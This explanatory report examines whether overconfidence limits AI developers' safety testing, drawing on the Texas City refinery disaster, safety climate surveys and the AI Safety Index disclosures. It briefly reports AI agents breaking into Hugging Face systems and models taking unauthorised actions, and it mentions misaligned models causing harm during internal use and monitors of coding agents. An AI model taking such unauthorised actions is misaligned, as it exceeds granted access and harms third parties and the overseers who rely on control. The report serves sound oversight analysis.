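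*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies the theory to AI companies. Emilio Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and argue that all four now operate in AI development:

- Production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- False assurance, in which people treat past success as proof of safety.
- Structural secrecy, in which information gets lost between departments and levels of management.
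- Erosion of independent oversight, in which regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

Of the four mechanisms, only false assurance is a form of overconfidence, although the other three can encourage it. Confidence may therefore be a small part of the problem even if all four are at work.

Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as "conceptual rather than empirical". They chose their cases, which also include Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that the cases show how such failures develop but not how often the same conditions end in disaster. They also acknowledge that their evidence about AI companies can be interpreted another way. A company that loosens its safety policy, for example, may have grown used to a risk, or it may have learned that the old rule did no good.

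One proposed way to tell learning from normalization is to compare the dates of policy changes with other events. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, and changes that follow a competitor's release would suggest normalization. This test is useful, but it doesn't isolate confidence, because a company that is fully aware of the risk might also loosen its policy to keep up with a competitor's release.

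In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on a wider range of disasters. They argue that AI researchers focus on the safety of individual components, such as a model or a filter, although accidents often come from how components, people and organisations interact.

One of their explanations for overconfidence is that organisations often calculate the risk of an accident by multiplying together each component's probability of failure, sometimes using the manufacturer's figures. Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 1 harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, only one request in a million gets past all three. But if 1 request in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all three, about a thousand times as many get through. BP's safeguards at Texas City were not independent either. The level indicator, the gauge glass and the backup alarm were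 all out of order on the same day, in a refinery that tended to run equipment until it failed.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a company explaining away a check. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank collapsed. An AI developer could likewise adjust an evaluation after a worrying result, and might well have a plausible technical reason for doing so.

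Kroll and colleagues choose their examples to illustrate lessons, so their paper has the same weakness as accident investigations, and they do not estimate how often organisations with these faults avoid disaster. They also reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself or about hypothetical future systems, so their lessons are meant for AI already in use. Applying those lessons to a developer's fears about a much more powerful model goes beyond their argument.

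### Where the comparison with a refinery breaks down

A refinery has written standards for things like the level of liquid in a tower, so an investigator can measure how far its operators strayed from them. AI developers often have no settled standards. Barkett and colleagues think this makes their concern more serious, because people can't correct a drift they can't see. The lack of standards also makes the theory harder to test, because without an agreed safe limit it is unclear whether a change in practice is an improvement, a lapse or neither.

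AI systems also change much faster than refineries do. Texas City's operators had started up the same tower many times, so each uneventful start-up was at least some evidence that the next would be safe. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so its predecessor's good record is weaker evidence that it is safe, and a developer that relied on that record would be making a worse mistake than BP's operators did. AI developers also face people who try to get around their safeguards, which Texas City's operators did not.

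AI developers have an advantage in other respects. Even in a bad year, a refinery has few serious leaks to learn from. An AI company can record millions of interactions and count how often a safeguard nearly failed, if it decides in advance what counts as a near failure. It can also test its own system by attacking it repeatedly at little risk, whereas BP could not safely overfill a tower as a test.

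Refinery workers could die in an explosion, so they have a strong reason to worry about one and to tell someone. Most failures of an AI system would hurt its users or strangers rather than its engineers, so the engineers may feel less of the fear that the consultants found at Texas City.

Barkett and colleagues point out that AI companies talk about catastrophic risk far more than NASA or Boeing did before their disasters. The AI companies' record of incidents will help to show how much this difference matters. But people at the Texas City refinery talked about danger too. In November 2004, the refinery's leaders showed its supervisors photographs of the 23 workers who had died there since 1974, then told the supervisors to improve safety mainly by following the work rules.

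## Can safety climate surveys reveal misplaced confidence?

Two months before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, consultants asked staff there about safety and found them exceptionally afraid of a disaster, while BP's senior executives thought safety was improving. A safety climate survey asks a whole workforce similar questions. If leaders rate safety much higher than the people who work with the hazard do, the leaders may be too confident.

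### How the questionnaires work

The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first safety climate questionnaire in 1980. Zohar had picked out themes from earlier research, such as whether top managers involve themselves in safety, how much priority it gets, and whether managers and employees discuss it openly and often. Many other questionnaires followed, but their questions rarely grouped into the same themes from one workplace to the next. Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011), who describe this history in *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, designed the questionnaire of that name to work in different industries and countries.

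NOSACQ-50 has 50 statements, 22 about management and 28 about respondents and their colleagues. One example from Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment (2026) is "We who work here break safety rules in order to complete work on time". Another is that management encourages people to follow the rules even when the schedule is tight. Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Strong agreement scores 4 for a favourable statement and 1 for an unfavourable one.

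The statements form seven scales. Researchers average each person's answers on each scale, then average those scores across a group, such as a department or all the managers. The centre's guide, *Interpreting the Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire NOSACQ-50 results*, treats a group score above 3.30 as good and one below 2.70 as low.

Averaging the answers can hide disagreement. If half a department scores 4 and the other half scores 2, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had scored 3. A company looking for misplaced confidence therefore has to compare the scores of groups that might see different things.

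NOSACQ-50 also doesn't measure confidence, so confidence has to be inferred. Kines and colleagues deliberately left out questions about how risky people think their work is, because the answers depend heavily on personal traits, including optimism and perceived control. This makes sense for measuring a group's shared climate, but it leaves out the belief that matters most to the claim about AI developers.

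### When managers rate safety higher than workers

Managers usually decide how much to spend on safety, while workers see whether the equipment works and people follow procedures. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, a survey that asked both groups about the permit system might have shown before the fire that staff often ignored it.

Some difference between managers and workers is normal, however. By June 2026 the National Research Centre for the Working Environment had collected answers from 108,748 workers and 32,812 managers and supervisors. The managers scored higher on all seven scales, by 0.10 to 0.20 points. The sample is not representative, because it includes only companies interested enough in safety to run the survey. Still, a company can't conclude much about its own managers from a gap of this size.

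*Occupational Safety Climate and Shift Work* (Bergh, Shahriari and Kines, 2013) found wider gaps at two chemical plants in Sweden. The plants had about 300 employees together, and 60% gave usable answers to the survey. The table compares the plants' scores with the gaps in the international database.

| Scale | Managers | Workers | Gap | Gap in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management's priority on safety | 3.48 | 3.13 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
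| Management's encouragement of workers to take part in safety | 3.51 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Management's fairness after accidents | 3.70 | 3.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Workers' commitment to safety | 3.42 | 3.44 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Workers' refusal to accept risks | 3.26 | 3.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Communication and trust among colleagues | 3.56 | 3.48 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Trust in safety systems | 3.59 | 3.53 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

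Only the three gaps about management were statistically significant. Managers rated management more highly than workers did, which may only reflect a tendency to rate themselves favorably. The two groups nearly agreed on trust in safety systems, the scale that comes closest to measuring confidence in control. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that these managers overrated their safeguards.

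Distance from danger can also produce a gap in ratings. At one of the plants, daytime workers rated management's priority on safety at 3.40, while shift workers rated it at 2.97. None of these workers were managers, but the difference is larger than the one between managers and workers. Bergh and colleagues suggest that the shift workers worked closer to the production line, where accidents seemed to be more common. Other studies have found that people who have experienced an accident or a dangerous situation rate the safety climate lower.

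Managers and workers may give different answers for other innocent reasons. Managers may have approved repairs that workers have yet to see. Workers who are angry about pay may give management lower scores on everything, and managers may give the answers they think the company wants. When the two groups disagree, someone still has to find out which is right.

A small gap between managers' and workers' scores doesn't show that their confidence is justified. If everyone in an organisation has gradually come to accept a danger, as Vaughan thought had happened at NASA, both groups may rate the organisation's safety highly.

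### The survey of BP's refineries

The Baker Panel could not find a suitable questionnaire specifically about process safety, so it wrote its own. The 65 statements covered six themes: reporting, commitment to process safety, supervisors' support, procedures and equipment, workers' professionalism and power to act, and training. In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries (72%) took part.

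The table shows the percentage of operators and of operations managers who gave an unfavourable answer to three of the statements.

| Refinery | Management backs process safety with actions, not just slogans (operators / managers) | Pressure does not lead to cutting corners (operators / managers) | After an incident, management cares more about fixing hazards than blame (operators / managers) |
|---|---|---|---|
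| Toledo | 54 / 12 | 49 / 14 | 50 / 5 |
| Texas City | 29 / 6 | 35 / 16 | 46 / 17 |
| Whiting | 16 / 4 | 28 / 7 | 25 / 7 |
| Carson | 17 / 0 | 19 / 15 | 16 / 5 |
| Cherry Point | 12 / 5 | 11 / 5 | 7 / 0 |

The panel thought BP's management should pay particular attention wherever more than 25% of a group answered unfavourably. Operators at Toledo and Texas City exceeded that threshold on each of the three statements, while the unfavourable share among their managers was always below 20%. In interviews, Toledo's senior managers typically told the panel that production did not override process safety, but middle managers were more sceptical and hourly workers widely disagreed.

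At Texas City, the refinery's health and safety staff mostly agreed with the operators. Of these specialists, 30% doubted that management's commitment went beyond slogans and 32% thought pressure led people to cut corners. Their answers make it harder to dismiss the operators' views as resentment or ignorance. At Toledo, the specialists were much less critical than the operators, though there were fewer than 25 of them.

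The gaps between managers' and operators' answers bear some relation to physical danger. Averaged over the three statements, they were widest at Toledo and Texas City, the two refineries that had recorded by far the most escapes of hazardous material. With five refineries, this match would occur by chance one time in ten. The operators' answers alone were enough to identify these two refineries, so comparing them with the managers' answers didn't help to find where the danger was. The comparison is more useful for showing whether managers had noticed the problem.

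The survey took place 14 months after the explosion, so it can't show that a gap predicts disaster. The explosion may have widened the gap by making operators more critical. It may also have narrowed it by changing managers' minds, since many Texas City managers admitted in June 2006 that production had in effect taken priority over process safety. Nobody had run the survey before, so there are no earlier results for comparison.

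The survey also went only to people at the refineries, so it left out BP's senior executives, who had been the most confident people at the company. A company that wants to test its leaders' confidence has to survey them too.

The panel published its questionnaire, but few other companies seem to have used it. For *The impact of the BP baker report*, Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues (2011) surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list. Of the 331 respondents who had read at least some of the panel's report, 62.5% thought that at least three-quarters of its findings applied to other plants. Yet respondents indicated that few organisations had given the questionnaire to their own staff. Only 384 of the 5,106 people invited replied, so the true level of use is uncertain.

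### Do the answers predict accidents?

Most studies compare survey scores with past accidents, because companies already have those records. But an accident can lower people's opinion of safety, so a link between low scores and past accidents doesn't show that low scores predict future accidents.

In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) tested whether safety climate predicts later incidents and whether earlier incidents predict safety climate. In 2007 they surveyed a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals, and matched answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites with each site's incidents in the year before and the year after. Employees rated 12 statements about process safety, some from the Baker Panel's survey. The incidents were environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage. The company graded them by severity, and those in the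 most serious grade were too rare to analyse.

Only three of the 12 statements had a statistically significant link with incidents. Sites where employees thought the housekeeping was good had fewer environmental releases and fires, both before and after the survey. Sites where employees thought safety problems were corrected promptly showed a similar pattern. Belief that the site prevented large backlogs of work was linked only to environmental releases before the survey.

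The strongest correlation with later incidents was −0.44, between housekeeping scores and minor fires. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and one of this size means that housekeeping scores could account for about a fifth of the variation in fires between sites. However, only five of the 144 correlations the researchers calculated with later incidents were significant, and chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold.

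The five results are more convincing than this suggests, because they all pointed in the expected direction and involved just two related statements. Three also passed a stricter 1% threshold, which only one or two would be expected to pass by chance. There is probably a real link, but a narrow one. The study also seems to have compared numbers of incidents without adjusting for site size, and large sites may simply have more incidents and more mess.

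One of the statements with no link to incidents was that site management focused on process safety in audits, self-assessments and inspections (its correlations were all between −0.05 and 0.07). Payne and colleagues suggest that some statements showed no link because the company was so well run that most sites gave similar answers. That explanation doesn't fit this statement well, because its scores varied between sites as much as those for any other. Employees may be better at judging whether a workplace is tidy than whether an audit checks the right things.

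A later study gave even less support for using these surveys as a warning. In *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023) surveyed 748 people in 36 departments of an oil and gas company in the Middle East between October 2018 and January 2019. They asked one set of questions about process safety and another about safety in general, and compared the results with incidents from 2009 to 2020.

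Departments with more process safety incidents in 2010, 2011 and 2013 had a better process safety climate in 2018. The researchers suggest that managers had made improvements after the incidents. But the correlation was positive in all 12 years, including the two after the survey, though it was significant only in 2010, 2011 and 2013. Another possible explanation is that departments doing more dangerous work have more incidents and hold more safety briefings. Survey statements about such briefings accounted for much of the correlation.

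Neither set of questions significantly predicted incidents in 2019 or 2020, and the general safety climate was not significantly linked to recorded incidents in any year. With only 36 departments, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The company had also reorganised its departments over the years, and it was often hard to decide which one an incident belonged to.

Incident records may be unreliable as well. People in the 2023 study who rated the safety climate more highly were slightly less likely to say that their group had left injuries unreported. A department where people are afraid to speak up may therefore have a poor safety climate but few recorded incidents. Comparing surveys with records would then make the surveys look less useful than they are.

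Other research is more favourable to climate surveys. A meta-analysis of 53 studies, cited by Payne and colleagues, found that safety climate was linked to both earlier and later injuries, though slightly more strongly to earlier ones. But BP was misled by its injury figures, so evidence that surveys predict injuries does not show that they would warn of an explosion. Neither of the process safety studies compared managers' answers with workers', so they also do not show whether a gap between the two predicts anything.

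### Staff surveys at AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has created a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey, developed with Coventry University, asks what concerns employees might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how they evaluate concerns and which channels they could use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

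The results could show whether bad news can reach the people who decide about releases, but probably not whether those people are too confident. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. People with worries may also be more likely to take part, although AIWI checks for inconsistent answers and includes questions to screen out impostors.

Other evidence of staff opinion is weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers joined a letter in July 2026 as concern about AI grew. Because the signatories were self-selected, the letter doesn't show what colleagues who didn't sign think. Fortune also mentions a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. A researcher could hold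 that belief about the technology and still fully trust their own employer's safeguards.

Some outsiders send questionnaires to the companies instead of surveying their staff. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that five of nine companies completed one from the Future of Life Institute. A company's official answers will tend to reflect its managers' views, which are the views that need testing.

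The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies a reason to pay attention to their culture. Measure 8.3 of its safety and security chapter commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examples include regularly telling employees about the whistleblower policy and letting people inside the company challenge decisions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on the code, also has a section on risk culture.

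A company can formally allow challenges while its staff are too frightened to make them. At the Toledo refinery, 52% of operators said they could not challenge management's process safety decisions without fear of the consequences, but only 25% said this about their own supervisor. An AI company could ask its testers both questions. If testers felt free to disagree with their team leader but not with the executives who approve releases, the executives might be hearing too little bad news.

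### Comparing confidence with what happens later

A survey designed to detect overconfidence would need to ask for predictions that someone can check. Before each release, an AI company could privately ask the managers who approve it and the staff who tested the model for the probability of events such as these:

- An outside team with two weeks and a fixed budget gets past the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.
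- Another round of red-teaming finds a serious flaw.
- Within 90 days of release, the company discovers a serious flaw that its own tests missed.

In the checking formula, the question about another round corresponds to *pd*, the chance that a flaw exists and the check finds it. The company could learn the true figure by running the extra round on a random sample of models, including ones everyone thinks are safe.

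Suppose that over several releases the company collects 20 such predictions. The managers put the probability at 5% each time, the testers put it at 20%, and four of the events happen. If the managers' figure were right and the events were independent, the chance of four or more happening would be only about 1.6%, so the managers would look overconfident and the testers well calibrated. If none of the events happened, the testers would look too worried.

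The survey should also ask managers whether they want more testing and, if not, why. A manager might expect more testing to find nothing, or might expect it to find a flaw but be unwilling to let a rival release first. Only the first answer suggests that confidence is limiting the checks. The company could compare these answers with the amount of testing it did to get evidence on all three links in the claim.

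Keeping answers anonymous would be difficult, because few people approve releases and testing teams may be small. The Baker Panel did not report results for groups of fewer than 15. An AI company could ask an outside organisation to hold the individual answers and report only how well each group predicted events. It should also avoid tying bonuses to the scores. The Baker Panel warned that paying people for low injury rates can discourage them from reporting injuries. Managers who are paid when their optimistic predictions prove correct might discourage staff from reporting flaws.

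The biggest risk is that a confident company will search too little and then treat finding few flaws as proof that it was right. Suppose managers predict that 5% of their models have a serious flaw, when 20% actually do. If follow-up checks catch only a quarter of the flawed models, the company will find flaws in 5% of its models, and the prediction will look correct. To prevent this, the company would have to set the amount of follow-up testing before asking for predictions, and include some models with known flaws to measure how many the checks catch.

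## How much do AI developers check, and is confidence what limits it?

AI developers disclose little about how much they check their systems. One of the fullest comparisons is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents until 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

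### What the companies disclose

The table shows what the five companies told the institute about checks on their leading models.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Longest access for any tester | Outside tests finished before broad internal use? | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 7 | 2 to 3 weeks | No | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 to 3 weeks | No answer | No answer |
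| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 | No answer | Yes | No figure |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | No answer | No answer | No figure |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable | "10+" |

The number of outside testers is a poor guide to how thorough the testing was. Some of Meta's eight testers helped to design tests and interpret results, so they were partly advisers. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but let the institute read the model's full reasoning when looking for signs of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour the developer did not intend. OpenAI and Meta each gave at least one outside tester a version of their model that would not refuse harmful requests.

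OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave testers at most two to three weeks with a model, and some may have had much less. Some testers now get days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

Z.ai was the only company to say how many people work on technical safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams. Even full figures would be hard to compare, because Z.ai's team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, while OpenAI's list includes long-term research. The numbers can also change quickly. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says Anthropic has been moving a significant number of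 researchers from capabilities to safety and alignment.

The questionnaire had no question about spending. Some companies publish the prizes they offer outsiders for finding flaws, and these prizes are small by the industry's standards. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new method of getting round its safeguards against harmful biological questions, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar method on GPT-5.5, and Google pays up to $20,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to risk, but he gave no figure there. That fraction probably includes safety research and policy work as well as checking.

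The Future of Life Institute found no mention of any of the nine companies having outsiders review the quality of its own evaluations. It also found no "human uplift trial" of the models it examined. In these trials, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without, to measure how much difference the model makes. Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but not on Opus 4.7.

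Checks before internal use matter because a model can do damage before its public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that a clever misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests, Axios reported. OpenAI completed its outside tests only after staff had been using the model widely, and it said the same in an earlier questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute. As another safeguard, it uses an AI monitor to review its internal coding agents' actions and reasoning.

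### How the institute's views may affect the grades

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C in the main table, although OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the text. For risk assessment, the category closest to checking, all three received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The other four companies failed.

The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns, as Axios points out. Two of the 37 indicators also favour companies that cooperate or agree with the institute: whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and controllable. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each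 category equally, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall grade. The reviewers' own standards probably matter more, because they chose the weights. A strict panel might lower every company's grade without changing the ranking much.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and equip with their own safety controls. Mistral's low grade may therefore partly reflect a disagreement about who should check its models.

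The companies' answers are more useful here than the grades, but the Future of Life Institute could not verify them. The institute also acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing could get the same grade as one that barely tests. Amodei has admitted a similar problem with Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

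### What leaders and staff say about their control

Many people at these companies don't sound confident. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. The letter that employees of AI developers signed in July called for tools to slow automated AI development.

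Hubinger and Marks were responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned and had previously worked at OpenAI. Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race. If he is right, misplaced confidence could be part of the problem at OpenAI, while the problem at Anthropic is competition. But Coxon is only one observer, and he may have judged his former colleagues harshly because he had just resigned in protest.

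Marks also wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are, though this is an impression rather than a survey result. Investigators found the opposite at BP, where workers were frightened and senior executives were reassured. If Marks is right, the people who decide about releases are concerned, at least at the companies Marks knows.

Leaders also express confidence, sometimes in the same week as alarm. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" two days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail". In November he wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals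 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei is confident about what developers can achieve if they take enough care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that developers can change the risk. The executives in March and Shapira's review drew a similar distinction between fixed odds and risks they could change. Believing that they can change the risk can encourage developers to check their systems.

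Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to take this position because it is the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while trying to set an example. If so, the confidence comes from the business strategy, and evidence against Amodei's position may do little to change it unless the strategy changes.

Fear of AI in general also doesn't rule out confidence in a particular model, and both might be justified. Anthropic described the alignment risk from Claude Opus 4.7 as "very low", though higher than for some earlier models. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Hubinger's estimate covers every developer's systems over ten years, while a company deciding whether to run another test needs the probability that one model has a serious flaw,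 which is *p* in the checking formula.

Neither alarmed nor reassuring statements reliably show what the speaker believes. Alarm can advertise how powerful a product is, and reassurance can attract customers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

### Five possible limits on checking

At least four things other than confidence could explain limited checking. The table shows what one would expect if each were the main cause.

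| Main limit | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Companies that see the least risk check least. Bad surprises lead to more checking even if rivals do not slow down. |
| Competition | Companies cut the checks that cause delay. They promise more caution if rivals do the same. |
| Harm that falls on outsiders | Companies check most for harms that cost them money, and add checks when lawsuits make a harm expensive. |
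| Immature test methods | Companies use the good tests that exist but still can't tell whether a model is safe. |
| Too few qualified testers | Testers turn work away, and companies make full use of the testers they can get. |

### Confidence

Differences between companies give some support to the claim that confident developers check less. The reviewers found Mistral the most dismissive of risks from frontier AI, and it received an F for risk assessment. The three companies that tied for the top grade in that category have all published detailed plans for managing severe risks. But Mistral may have a smaller budget than they do, and its models may be less dangerous, which would give it good reasons to test less.

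xAI does not fit the pattern. Its founder, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, yet reviewers found "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment. Anthropic, some of whose senior staff are openly alarmed, named fewer outside testers than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. One reviewer described its "external footprint" as minimal. A company that trusts its own tests too much might behave this way, spending heavily on internal work while seeing little value in outsiders. But a company could also limit outside access for security or convenience.

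The strongest alarm about AI is hard to reconcile with the idea that confidence is the main limit on checking. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% over a decade, spread evenly over 40 major releases, or about 0.26% for each. The $2 million check from the earlier example, with its 60% detection rate, would then be worthwhile if the loss exceeded about $1.3 billion. Human extinction would be a far greater loss. Someone who believed this and still accepted limited checking would need a reason other than confidence, such as doubt that the check would find the problem, or a belief that delay would let a more reckless company get ahead. However, the people who hold such beliefs may not control the testing budget.

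Companies' responses to bad surprises are mixed evidence on whether confidence limits their checking. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security, Axios reported. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. The slowdown and pauses suggest that new information about risk can change what companies do. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or competition may have shortened the pause.

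### Competition

Competition explains the changes in companies' promises better than confidence does. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. If Anthropic and OpenAI had only become more confident in their safeguards, they would have had no obvious reason to mention competitors.

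The companies set the same condition for supporting a wider slowdown. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time. Nolan reported that Marks also blames commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Shorter testing times before release fit this explanation too. Testing before internal use can also make staff wait for a model that might speed up their work. OpenAI avoids this delay by finishing outside tests after internal use has begun.

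But competition for time does not easily explain why none of the nine companies reported an independent review of its evaluations, because a reviewer could examine test records after release without delaying anything. A company might see no need for a review because it trusts its own evaluators, which would be the kind of confidence the claim describes. It might also fear that a bad review would help people sue it, or it might not want to pay for one.

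Companies also have a reason to overstate the role of competition. Blaming rivals lets a company admit that it could be more careful while presenting itself as the responsible one. How it behaves when it has a large lead, or when a rival delays a release, would be better evidence of competition's effect than its explanations.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

If companies check too little mainly because outsiders bear the harm, lawsuits should change what the companies test for. OpenAI's handling of mental health is consistent with that. It has faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to harm themselves, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it now tests every major model before launch for effects on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated conversations with many turns. But public criticism or concern for users could have led to the same tests,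 and OpenAI may also have learned from the lawsuits that the risk was larger than it thought.

Tests for biological weapons are harder to explain this way. A biological attack would mostly hurt outsiders, and a company could pay for only a small part of the damage. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all test for this danger in detail. One reviewer complained that companies define dangerous capabilities so narrowly that they overlook harms that have already happened, including deaths. Companies may test for weapons because governments expect it, a disaster would ruin them, or their staff care about it.

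Developers' attitudes to regulation are weak evidence of whether they check too little because they are confident or because others bear most of the harm. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a Californian law that requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A company could oppose such a law either because it bears little of the harm it causes or because it is sure its models are safe. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. This doesn't suggest that Anthropic wants outsiders to bear the harm it causes, although a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals might expect such liability to hurt its rivals more.

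### Immature test methods

More money would achieve little if nobody knew how to test for the most serious dangers. According to Axios, Hubinger wrote in September that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques. Anthropic acknowledged that recent models had scored close to the maximum on nearly all its puzzle-style hacking tests. It also found it hard to be confident whether a model could help make known biological or chemical weapons, but still applied its stronger safeguards to Opus 4.7.

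These admissions are evidence against simple overconfidence, because the companies acknowledge that their tests can't settle the matter. They also imply that the tests have a low detection rate (*d* in the checking formula), which makes another test of the same kind less valuable. Such a company might sensibly spend money on developing better tests or adding safeguards instead.

However, companies don't use all the methods they already have. Human uplift trials are possible now, since Anthropic has run them. Independent reviewers could look for mistakes in ordinary evaluations without any scientific breakthrough. OpenAI has trained an open model on biological and hacking tasks to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, but did not do this with GPT-5.5. It said that testing a version without refusals was more appropriate because outsiders can't alter GPT-5.5's internal settings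 as they can an open model's. That may be a good reason, but the other omissions suggest that immature methods are not the only thing limiting how much companies check.

Some better tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test that used serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it. At the higher price, 20 flaws would cost $2 million. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Developers of that size could afford such a test far more easily than the companies that test their models. They may still have good reasons not to buy the flaws,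 since the purchases would support a market that also supplies criminals and hostile governments.

### Too few qualified testers

Outside testing depends on a small group of organisations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all listed Apollo Research as an outside tester for the models in the table. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and Irregular, which tests hacking ability, worked for both OpenAI and Meta. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, citing limited capacity and a longer-term assessment already under way with OpenAI.

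The European Union's code of practice allows for a shortage of qualified independent evaluators. Companies that sign it must use such evaluators unless they have shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one, or have made reasonable efforts to find a suitable evaluator and failed.

A shortage of testers can't explain why those who do have time get only days of access. If testers were the scarcest resource, companies would have reason to give the ones they found as much access as they could use. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all capped how much outside testers could use the model, although the cap was higher than for ordinary customers. Computing power may also be scarce, and giving outsiders more access increases security risk.

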